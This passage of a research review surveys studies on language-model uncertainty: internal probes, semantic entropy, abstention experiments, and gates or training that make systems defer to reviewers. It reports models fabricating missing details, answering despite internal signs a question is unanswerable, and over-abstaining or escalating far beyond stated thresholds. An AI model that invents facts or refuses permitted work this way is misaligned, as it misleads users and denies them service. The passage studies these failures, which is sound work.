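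Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was already in the output. The model always favoured "yes", but less strongly for invalid conclusions, so the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. Adjusting only the threshold for answering "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Because the model always said "yes", its errors were exactly the invalid conclusions, and a system could have used output confidence to predict them with the same AUROC.

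The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 in this model to 0.008 in Qwen3-8B. The models did retain some information internally, since the probe found the right verdict for 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model misjudged. All of these problems were synthetic, so the gap may be larger for factual recall, for which Villuri and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of a 40% relative gap.

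In a separate experiment, models wrote the conclusions themselves. A baseline using ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, matched or beat the hidden-state probes on new problems. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the baseline reached an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states. These models often failed by writing fragments, which were visible without access to the internals.

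### Semantic entropy

Conflict can also appear between runs. To compute semantic entropy, which comes from Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), a system samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates

$$SE = -\sum_c p(c) \ln p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of probability in group $c$. If six of ten sampled answers mean Canberra and four mean Sydney, the semantic entropy is 0.67. If all ten are different ways of saying Canberra, it is 0, whereas ordinary token entropy might be high because the wording varies.

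*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes semantic entropy as a strong detector across tasks, but says it requires several generations per question and can't identify the cause of the uncertainty. Semantic entropy also doesn't show internal conflict as defined here, because each answer comes from a separate run. A model whose final distribution is split between Canberra and Sydney will produce both answers over repeated runs, whether or not there was conflict in its middle layers. Semantic entropy is therefore best treated as an output baseline that a measure of conflict has to outperform. Li, Ma and Wang included agreement across samples in their output baseline for this reason.

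Semantic entropy probes, the SEP column in the TriLens table, avoid the repeated sampling because they are trained to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of one run. In the TriLens experiments they averaged 0.685, about the same as the untrained entropy score. That may understate their value, because a probe designed to predict how much a model's own answers vary isn't well suited to judging supplied answers. But even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss the errors that semantic entropy misses.

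### Confident errors with and without a rival answer

Conflict could help most when a model is confidently wrong even though it knows the right answer. *HACK* (2025), which classifies errors by the model's certainty and knowledge, found that models were highly certain in 9% to 43% of the errors they made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) had earlier found a range of 10% to 40%.

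These shares cover only errors that a model had the knowledge to avoid, so the share among all errors should be lower. A model can also know an answer without giving it measurable support in the run that goes wrong. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), the right answer can be among the model's least probable outputs, where reinforcement learning can still find it and make it more probable. A competing answer that weak would barely change the model's output confidence, and a lens might miss it too.

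To be useful alongside output confidence, a conflict signal must rarely flag confident right answers. In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 right ones and 25 wrong ones have high output confidence. The conflict signal flags 10 of those 25 wrong answers and 5% of the 700 right ones, so deferring the flagged cases means 45 reviews. With the earlier costs of 5 for a review and 50 for an error, the reviews cost 225 and prevent errors that would have cost 500. If the signal flags 15% of the right answers instead, the 115 reviews cost 575, which is more than they save. An AUROC over all questions doesn't show how often the signal flags confident right answers.

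Conflict should fail to signal an error when a model has learned one wrong answer and nothing competes with it. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as one where the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as it. Semantic entropy computed from the same samples is 0 for every such error, but it is also 0 for a right answer that the model always repeats, so it can't distinguish the two.

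Internal measures could still catch some of these errors, because a model might output Sydney every time while its middle layers support Canberra. The evidence suggests that these measures will miss others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) found one class of false answers whose hidden states formed distinct clusters, so detectors caught them reliably. In another class, the hidden states largely overlapped with those of factual answers, and standard detectors didn't work. The paper concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether the answer is true. A misconception that the model learned well would then look much like a fact.

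### What the gaps reflect

None of the gaps in the table below can be confidently attributed to conflict. The largest come from comparing trained detectors with untrained output scores or verbal confidence. The direct measures of opposition (feature rivalry and the disagreement term in TriLens) showed no clear advantage. Li, Ma and Wang provide the best evidence that internal states add information to a trained output baseline, but hidden states contain much besides conflict.

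| Study | Signal measured | What it predicted | Signal's AUROC | Output score's AUROC | Likely source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harshavardhan | Active features pointing in opposite directions | Errors in the model's own answers | 0.689 | 0.808 (top probability) | Conflict did worse |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Components' pushes towards answering or abstaining | Whether a question is answerable | 0.864 | 0.782 (untrained margin) | Training on labels; role of conflict untested |
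| Yang and colleagues | Entropy at three points per layer | Wrong answers, supplied in at least two of four datasets | 0.909 | 0.681 (untrained entropy) | Training and a weak baseline; disagreement term adds 0.001 |
| Liu, Jain and colleagues | Uncertainty and rank of the output token at each layer | Errors in the models' own answers | 0.71–0.94 | 0.49–0.78 (verbal confidence) | Training and a weak baseline, with some information from earlier layers |
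| Li, Ma and Wang, multiple choice | Hidden state combined with output signals | Errors in the models' own answers | 0.850 (Qwen), 0.808 (Llama) | 0.822, 0.769 (trained, with full response) | Information beyond the baseline, not shown to be conflict |
| Villuri and colleagues | Probe on hidden states | Whether a supplied conclusion is valid | 0.964 (0.6B), 0.989 (8B) | 0.887, 0.980 (untrained margin) | Training, and some information missing from the margin |
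| Qi and colleagues | Probe for a clash between expected and listed tools | Wrong choice of tool | 0.84 (Llama), 0.81 (Qwen) | Not compared | Unknown |

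## Experiments on whether models use internal signals to abstain

A signal inside a model can predict errors without affecting what the model does. If models already abstain when such a signal is strong, a system could offer them the option to defer. Otherwise, the system needs a separate program to read the signal and decide whether to defer.

### When models choose to abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) tested in four phases whether models use internal confidence to decide when to abstain. In the first phase, GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options and no way to abstain, and got 63.7% right. The researchers measured its output confidence in each answer and used separate questions to rescale that confidence to match accuracy as closely as possible. In another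 run, they showed the model its own answer and asked how likely it was to be right.

The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no right answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6%. Kumaran and colleagues modelled the probability of abstaining as

$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)$$

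where $C$ is confidence from the first phase, $D$ is a measure of the question's difficulty, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. In a fuller version of the model, confidence had about ten times the effect of difficulty, the question's wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia.

They report that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, which they call its implicit threshold. This figure depends on what else the regression includes. The published coefficients for confidence alone give a threshold of 2.746/4.871, or 56%.

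The other three models also abstained more when their confidence was lower, but none of the four was very selective. The table's last two columns are calculated from the reported shares of right, wrong and abstained responses. The last column assumes that adding the fifth option didn't change accuracy on the questions a model still answered.

| Model | Accuracy with no option to abstain | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered | Likely accuracy on abstained questions |
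|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 66% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 59% |

GPT-4o would probably have been right on 60% of the questions it declined, not far below its 69% accuracy on those it answered. With the earlier costs of 5 for a review and 50 for an error, answering is worthwhile only when accuracy is above 90%. Both groups fall short of that, so letting GPT-4o choose which questions to defer would not reduce costs compared with deferring them all.

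A separate program could have made better choices about which questions to answer by using GPT-4o's output confidence, which separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.746. If confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, answering only the most confident 43% of questions would give about 82% accuracy. GPT-4o's decisions therefore reflected its output confidence but did not use much of the information in it.

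### Steering a model towards or away from abstaining

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't show that one causes the other. In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues therefore steered Gemma 3 27B. They first computed a margin for each question,

$$m = C_{\text{best}} - C_{\text{abstain}}$$

which subtracts the model's confidence in abstaining from its confidence in the most probable of the four answers. They selected 25 questions with a high margin and 25 with a low one, all of which the model had answered correctly. The difference between the average activations for the two groups gave the steering vector.

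The researchers tested the vector on 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them. Averaged over steering at layers 30 to 40, the strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the low-confidence push and 53.7% with the high-confidence push. Steering thus changed how often the model abstained much more than it improved how well the model chose when to abstain.

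This is strong evidence that the model's internal state affects abstention, but it is less clear that the vector represents confidence in the answer. The margin includes the probability of abstaining, so the vector may partly push the model directly towards or away from the fifth option. The two groups of questions differed by 0.35 in average confidence in the answer and by 0.15 in confidence in abstaining.

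Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among possible routes, to examine how steering worked. One route was a redistribution of confidence between the answers and the fifth option:

$$M_1 = \Delta C_{\text{best}} - \Delta C_{\text{abstain}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change from the unsteered run. The other route was a change in policy, meaning a different chance of abstaining at the same level of confidence in the best answer. They attributed 67% of the total effect to redistributed confidence and 26% to policy. A direct effect also remained, and the shares don't add up exactly because the model of abstention is nonlinear.

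The 67% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option's probability exceeded that of the top answer. $M_1$ is the change in the difference between those two probabilities, so redistributed confidence was almost certain to explain much of the effect, whatever the vector represented.

### Following an instructed threshold

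In the fourth phase, the researchers prompted each model to judge silently how confident it was and to answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold $T$, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Otherwise, the model was to choose option 5 to consult an "oracle" model. This comes closest to deferring to a human, although the case would go to another model.

GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose and less when its confidence from the first phase was high. The two had similar effects. Leaving aside a small effect of difficulty, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was

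$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

with both quantities in percent. At a confidence of 80%, $T_{50}$ is about 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would always answer there, since 80% is well above 46%, yet GPT-4o abstained half the time. By this formula, it was too cautious at every level of confidence. Raising the instructed threshold by 10 points also improved accuracy on the answered questions by only about 1.1 points.

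With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. With that wording, Gemma's abstention depended on both the threshold and its confidence. An operator therefore can't assume that a model will apply a threshold just because the prompt includes one.

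### A richer internal state that is no better at detecting errors

Verbal confidence was worse than output confidence at separating right from wrong answers in all four models, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. Yet adding it to output confidence improved predictions of abstention. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) adds causal evidence from Gemma 4 31B, where steering along the part of a verbal-confidence direction unrelated to output confidence changed how often the model abstained.

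To look for a common source of verbal and output confidence, Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered in the first phase. The activations explained 39% of the variation in verbal confidence and 58% of the variation in output confidence. They explained 27 percentage points more of the variation in verbal confidence than output confidence did alone. Neither confidence measure added more than 0.3 points to what the activations explained about the other. The researchers conclude that both measures are partial readouts of a richer internal state.

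That richer state did not predict errors any better. A probe on the activations separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for output confidence. The probe was trained on only about 2,000 questions, so it may have missed useful information, but the experiment provides no evidence that a deferral system would catch more errors by reading the activations.

The extra information seems to concern abstention itself. Activations from the first phase predicted abstention in the second with an AUROC of 0.75 after the researchers controlled for the probabilities of all four options, their entropy, the margin between the top two, and several properties of the question. The part of the correctness probe's score that the confidence measures didn't explain predicted abstention barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51. Kumaran and colleagues don't know what the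 extra information is.

The internal signal could include internal conflict, but the study measured confidence and didn't test for conflict directly. Even the steering margin, which compares answering with abstaining, is calculated from the final probabilities, so it can't show whether opposing influences cancelled out inside the network.

### Recognising an unanswerable question and answering anyway

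Unanswerable questions are a clearer test of whether models act on internal signals, because abstaining is the right response whatever answer the model favours. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models maths problems with missing, ambiguous or unrealistic conditions, and prompted the models to write "I don't know" if a problem lacked enough information. Abstention rates ranged from 16.9% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to 54.2% for Qwen3-14B.

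In some failed runs, the model made up the missing information. In one, it invented a handling charge of $9.99 and used it to calculate an answer. In other failed runs, the model kept returning to the same problem until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens, sometimes after writing that it didn't have enough information.

The researchers then interrupted failed runs and asked for an immediate answer. The models abstained correctly in more than half of the runs that had failed to finish. They could often explain what was wrong with the problem too, but the prompt for this explanation had told them the problem was unanswerable.

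A linear probe on the models' activations also distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems. Its accuracy rose during the reasoning and exceeded 80% in most models by the end. Since the probe averaged readings over all the text so far, it may have partly detected doubts that the model had already written down. A program could detect those doubts from the text alone, without access to the activations.

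The models had often failed to abstain even when their activations contained signs that a problem was unanswerable. Liu and colleagues built a system that monitors the activations for these signs and then encourages the model to abstain. This raised correct abstention from 16.9% to 60.9% in the Llama model and from 54.2% to 78.2% in Qwen3-14B, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

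An experiment posted on an online forum found an even larger gap in Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe at the end of the prompt distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two groups. Yet the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. It was slightly more likely to answer questions that the probe scored as more clearly unanswerable.

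This gap needs careful interpretation because the model also abstained on 641 of 2,337 answerable questions (27%), so its abstentions barely depended on whether a question had an answer. The questions came from the SelfAware dataset, whose unanswerable questions include matters of opinion and hypothetical cases, where discussion can be more useful than abstaining. A small language model classified which responses were abstentions, and the experimenter checked only 15 of its labels by hand.

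The probe's accuracy may also be weak evidence of hidden knowledge. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using only the words in SelfAware questions predicted answerability with an AUROC of 0.87. However, the paper also finds an internal signal that carries over to questions with very different wording, such as factual questions about invented countries, so the signal doesn't depend only on vocabulary.

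Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, reduced this problem by using closely matched pairs of maths and coding questions, one possible and one impossible. For example, `(1).startswith("1")` causes an error in Python because numbers have no `startswith` method, but models sometimes answered "True". Before the models began to answer, a single direction in their activations separated possible from impossible questions with an average AUROC of 0.939 across 11 models.

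This direction was almost perpendicular to the one associated with refusing harmful requests, with an average cosine similarity of 0.087. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Du and Hu conclude that the model represents the impossibility but that the signal isn't connected to its trained mechanism for refusing. However, models may have other ways to abstain. The similarity rose to about 0.40 when they compared the impossibility direction with one based on whether the model acknowledged that a question was invalid.

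Steering along the impossibility direction also changed how often models acknowledged the problem, in the strongest cases by 33 to 52 percentage points more than steering along random directions. The signal can therefore affect behaviour, but a large steering effect doesn't mean that a signal has much influence at its natural strength, as Che and Li found for known-entity features.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) found a similar gap in models that answer questions about images. In the circuit study by Nguyen and colleagues, late pushes towards abstaining were often too weak to reverse an earlier tendency to answer, which is one possible explanation for the gap.

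### Abstention triggered by the prompt

A model may also abstain because of how a question is presented. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models logic problems whose answers were all either true or false. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it on 34.5% of the problems, and their average accuracy fell from about 79% to 60%. The same change had little effect on multiple-choice questions with four options.

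When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. An extra option can therefore lead models to abstain even when its label is unrelated to uncertainty.

When the extra option was removed, the models got about 66% of the problems they had abstained on right. Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that the models could have answered, but guessing between true and false would give 50%. The models would score about 66% if they could solve about a third of these problems and guessed on the rest, so many of the abstentions may have reflected real uncertainty.

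These abstentions could still be useful for deferral. The models were right on about 91% of the problems they still answered, compared with 66% of those they declined. With the earlier costs and perfect reviewers, answering everything would cost about 10 per problem, deferring everything would cost 5, and deferring only the abstained problems would cost about 4.7. So a prompt that triggers too many abstentions by one standard can still produce a reasonable policy when errors are expensive.

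These runs showed some evidence of competing responses. In 40.6% of the abstentions, a separate classifier judged that the written reasoning had reached the right answer before the model chose "Unknown". The researchers also used the logit lens on versions of Olmo-3-7B. Adding the "Unknown" option raised the probability of that answer mainly in the later layers, and most strongly in a version trained to follow instructions. But the probability was almost the same for problems on which the model abstained unnecessarily and problems it got wrong even without the option, so it couldn't be used to identify which abstentions to overrule.

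### Decisions that don't follow stated confidence

If a model states its confidence accurately, it could in principle use that number to decide when to answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models do this when the cost of errors changes. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost $\lambda$ points. Answering is worthwhile when confidence $c$ satisfies

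$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The researchers stated the penalty in the prompt and varied it from 0.1 to 100. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 99% for a penalty of 100.

The models' decisions hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, they kept answering almost everything even when their own stated confidence implied that they should abstain. Telling them to use their confidence made almost no difference. By contrast, the instructed thresholds in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment did change behaviour, possibly because a model told about a penalty has to work out the threshold itself. However, the two studies also used different models and questions.

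Wang and colleagues then used an external rule to decide when each model should abstain, applying the correct threshold to the model's stated confidence. For penalties of 10 or more, this improved the average score of all ten models on the exam. GPT-5-nano's score, divided by a factor that grows with the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. A system can therefore benefit from taking this decision away from the model.

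Even so, every model still scored below 0, the score for abstaining on every question. The main reason is that stated confidence on this exam was far too high, and using it better couldn't make up for that. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 47 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model.

### What different kinds of abstention share

Internal signals could also affect abstention for the wrong reason. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa found directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests, and these directions partly overlap. In Qwen3-4B, the cosine similarity between the most effective directions was 0.16 for ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.19 for missing knowledge and harm, and 0.09 for ambiguity and harm. These values are small, but larger than is usual for random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions.

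Itai and colleagues found that steering the model along the ambiguity direction affected abstention on questions about invented things but not on harmful requests. Steering along either of the other two directions affected all three kinds. In one case, they subtracted the harm direction while the model answered a harmless question about who played a fictional film character. The model had said before steering that it didn't recall the character, but afterwards it invented an actress.

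An adjustment meant to reduce unnecessary refusals could therefore make a model guess more often, and one meant to reduce guessing could make it refuse more harmless requests. The evidence comes from only two small models, and the researchers tested each direction on questions built the same way as the ones used to find it. Anyone who steers a model to change when it defers should still measure all three kinds of abstention, because one could improve while another gets worse.

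## Training studies: building a policy that defers

A developer can make a system defer in one of two ways. One is to add an external gate, a separate program that scores each finished answer and withholds it if the score falls below a threshold. The other is to train the model itself to abstain, so that "I don't know" becomes one of its possible answers.

Either design could use internal conflict: a gate could take it as an input, and a trainer could use it to choose which questions the model should learn to decline. Some gates already use other internal signals. Nguyen and colleagues' policy uses component contributions, and the gate described in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) uses how strongly MLP blocks change the model's internal state. Most of the training studies use output confidence, correctness labels or general probes instead, so they provide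 more evidence about which design to choose than about the value of conflict.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every training question and sorted the questions by whether its answers matched the labels. They then trained the model on the correct answers, each followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. Users of the trained model can treat "I am unsure" as an abstention.

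One variant sorts the questions without labels. It samples ten answers to each question, computes their entropy and marks the half of the questions with the highest entropy as unsure. This variant was generally better than the original method at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The entropy measures disagreement between runs, not internal conflict, but the result shows that competition between answers can help decide which questions a model should learn to decline.

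*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, GRPO therefore reinforces the abstentions. If both earned −1, every response in that group would score the same and GRPO would reinforce none of them.

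On factual questions with retrieved documents, TruthRL cut the share of questions that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised the share it got right from 48.8% to 56.6%. The model's risk, the error rate among the questions it answered, fell from about 47% to 26%. But the model both answered better and abstained more, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from learning to abstain.

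### Separating better answers from better abstention

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separated the two effects by comparing systems at the same coverage. A gate can reach any coverage if its operator moves the threshold, while a model trained to abstain has only one. The researchers therefore adjusted the gate to match the trained model. At coverage $c$, the risk is

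$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. Answering ability, $G_{\text{ans}}$, is the net number of answers that training corrected (wrong answers made right minus right answers made wrong), divided by the number of questions answered. Distinguishing ability, $G_{\text{dis}}$, is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the starting model got wrong.

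For example, Qwen2.5-7B answered 72.7% of TriviaQA questions after TruthRL training. Its distinguishing ability was 86.2%, compared with 86.8% for a gate that used semantic entropy on the starting model. TruthRL's risk was 16.2% and the gate's was 22.1%. Better answers explain the whole difference, because TruthRL's answering ability was 6.1% and the gate couldn't improve any answers.

The same pattern held on average across three models and three sets of factual questions.

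| System at TruthRL's coverage | Answering ability | Distinguishing ability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 5.1% | 84.3% |
| Gate using the answer's average log-probability | 0% | 59.5% |
| Gate using the probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | 0% | 74.8% |
| Gate using semantic entropy | 0% | 84.6% |

A weak confidence score therefore makes abstention training look better at choosing when to abstain than it is.

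The formula is exact, but its terms don't completely separate the two abilities. Suppose training causes the model to lose a correct answer, and the trained model then abstains on that question. Abstaining is a good decision for the trained model, but it lowers $G_{\text{dis}}$ because the starting model had the question right. $G_{\text{dis}}$ may therefore understate how well TruthRL chooses when to abstain.

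A more direct test pairs the gate with an equally well-trained model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call their version Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select, or TAPS. They first trained each model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then fitted a gate to its answers. Their best gate on average was a simple probe trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using the model's final hidden state.

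The table gives average risks at matched coverage. UCPO is a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the credit for abstaining during training. The TruthRL row averages three versions with different rewards for abstaining.

| Method trained to abstain | Its risk | Probe gate on the starting model | TAPS with a probe | TAPS advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% | 1.5 points |
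| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% | 8.1 points |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% | 9.4 points |

TAPS's advantage over TruthRL comes entirely from one model, Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering. TAPS won all nine comparisons on that model, by an average of 5.1 points. On the other two models it won 8 of 18, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. These results show that TAPS can match TruthRL, but not that it is generally better. The gate beat R-Tuning and UCPO even without any accuracy training.

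An operator could also combine the designs. When the researchers added a probe gate to TruthRL on Qwen3-8B, the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage on two of the three datasets. But a gate can't recover an answer that the model never wrote, so a reviewer may receive a deferred case with no candidate answer to check.

### Setting how often the system answers

At the earlier costs of 5 per review and 50 per error, and assuming reviewers never err, accepting a set of answers with a risk above 10% costs more than deferring all of them. Every average risk in the table above is higher than 20%. The operator of a gate can raise its threshold to keep only the safest answers, but someone using a model that abstains by itself may have to retrain it.

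In principle, the trainer can set the threshold through the reward. If abstaining earns $r_{\text{abs}}$ on TruthRL's scale, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{1+r_{\text{abs}}}{2}$$

Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 thus correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Yet coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across these rewards in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In another test, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly everything when the reward was −1, and its coverage dropped abruptly at −0.9. Further increases in the reward had little consistent effect.

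A 90% threshold would require a reward of 0.8, which could make the model abstain on almost everything. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied training in which one response always earns $b$, while an attempt earns $r$ only if it succeeds. In their abstention experiment, "I don't know" earned $b$, and the model started with 70% accuracy on school maths problems. Their simplest prediction is that the model keeps attempting problems when

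$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

where $p$ is its success rate before this training. Across seven experimental conditions, no run above this threshold ended in collapse, which here means attempting at most 20% of the problems. Runs below it usually collapsed unless the model's success rate rose quickly enough.

On TruthRL's scale, with an abstention reward of 0.8, the equivalent condition is an average success rate above 90%. A model that averages 70% could learn to abstain even on questions it nearly always gets right, because an update on one question also affects others. It might not recover, because once a model abstains on almost every question, training can lose both its reward signal and the pull that normally keeps the model close to its original behaviour (*Abstention as an Action*, 2026).

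### Confidence signals after accuracy training

Accuracy training can also weaken the signals a gate depends on. In experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, this training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in every combination of model and dataset. But in Llama-3.1-8B, log-probability, semantic entropy and the model's judgement of its own answer often became much worse at separating right from wrong answers.

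The probe remained more reliable, but the researchers had refitted it to each trained model using that model's own answers and hidden states. The result therefore supports refitting but doesn't show that a probe fitted before training would keep working. Better answers often made up for weaker signals, so average risk over all levels of coverage fell in 28 of the 36 combinations of model, dataset and confidence score.

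A probe can sometimes keep working after training greatly changes a model's behaviour. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model to judge whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules, but rewarded it for false "yes" answers. After the model had learned to give these answers, a probe from before training still identified the right verdict in the simpler version of the task. The operator of a conflict gate can't count on this, because training may change how strongly components push towards an answer or the layer at which they do so.

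### Learning to follow a cost rule

A model could also decide for itself when to defer if it learned to weigh the harm of an error against the effort of a review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this on eight models, using records of human decisions about things like loans and hotel bookings. Each prompt described a case and gave the accuracy of a simple prediction rule for similar cases. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a person.

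The researchers estimated each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, but 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For two models the estimate exceeded 100%, so they would escalate more than half the time even with a perfect prediction rule. Larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious. Replacing one model with another could therefore greatly change the reviewers' workload, even with the same prompt.

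A model told that an error is four times as bad as escalating should escalate when its confidence is below 75%. This information alone raised the share of Qwen3.5-9B's decisions that matched the best policy only slightly, from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding extended reasoning raised it to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini reached 87.1% with both.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost rule that used the accuracy given in the prompt. The trained model's decisions matched the best policy 100% of the time, including on film ratings, which it hadn't seen in training. Across all the tests with different wordings and cost ratios, it made one error, on a case where the two costs were equal.

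When the prompt no longer gave the accuracy, the figure fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually choosing 75% to 85%. Even 84% overstates the model's ability, because the best decision is easy to guess when errors are far worse than escalating. When an error was four times as bad as escalating, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

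Fine-tuning therefore taught the model a calculation that ordinary code can do perfectly, but not how to estimate its own chance of being right. A confidence or conflict signal would have to supply that estimate.

### Handing over before the answer is finished

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, tested a gate that can hand a task to a stronger model, rather than to a person, while the first model is still writing. A logistic regression estimates how likely the finished answer is to be right, using the running averages of token entropy, log-probability and the margin between the top two tokens. The gate hands over the task as soon as this estimate falls below a fixed threshold.

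On 257 Python tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 62.3%, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 80.9%, and a system combining them solved 74.7%. The combined system handed 37% of the tasks to the larger model, on average after the smaller one had written 29% of its answer. It generated 2% fewer tokens than the smaller model alone, counting both models' tokens equally even though the larger model's take more compute. A gate that waited for the finished answer needed 41% more tokens than the smaller model alone to reach a similar accuracy.

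Waiting still makes more sense when the case goes to a person, especially since the estimate improved as the model wrote, from an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.76. But if an agent is about to do something irreversible, a late warning may be useless.

Shaikh also proves a limit on how much a poor estimate can cost. If $B$ is the true probability of success given the signals so far, $\hat{B}$ is the estimate and $L$ is the cost of an error, then at the threshold where finishing and handing over cost the same,

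$$\text{average extra cost} \le L\,\mathbb{E}\left[|B-\hat{B}|\right]$$

If the penalty for an error is 50 and the average misestimate is 0.05, the extra loss is at most 2.5 per question. Confident errors make the misestimate large. In a simulation where 30% of failures produced the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system asked for help less often.

Shaikh therefore recommends estimating the probability of success separately from the decision to escalate. The operator can then compute a new threshold without retraining if the price of a review changes, and people can check the estimate against later results. Both advantages would also apply to a gate that uses conflict between answers.

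### Internal signals as training targets and rewards

A model's own signals can also replace some of the labels in abstention training. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, measured each model's output confidence before training. They then trained the model to say "I'm not sure" on the questions where its confidence was lowest and to repeat its own answers on the rest.

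In Llama-3.1-8B, the error rate among answered questions fell from 44.5% to 16.4%, with the model answering 38% of questions. Using correctness labels to choose the questions gave an error rate of 14.9% at similar coverage, and the researchers found no detectable difference between the two methods in any of six models. They didn't compare the trained models with a gate that applies the same threshold to the same score, so the benefit of training is unclear. Their method also trains the model to repeat its confident errors. Choosing questions by conflict instead would test whether conflict identifies some of those errors.

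*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) uses agreement in meaning among a model's sampled answers as part of the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) rewarded Gemma-3-12B using probes on internal activations. The model wrote long factual answers, and two probes found the claims in them and flagged those that were probably false. The model then chose whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and two other probes scored its retractions and corrections.

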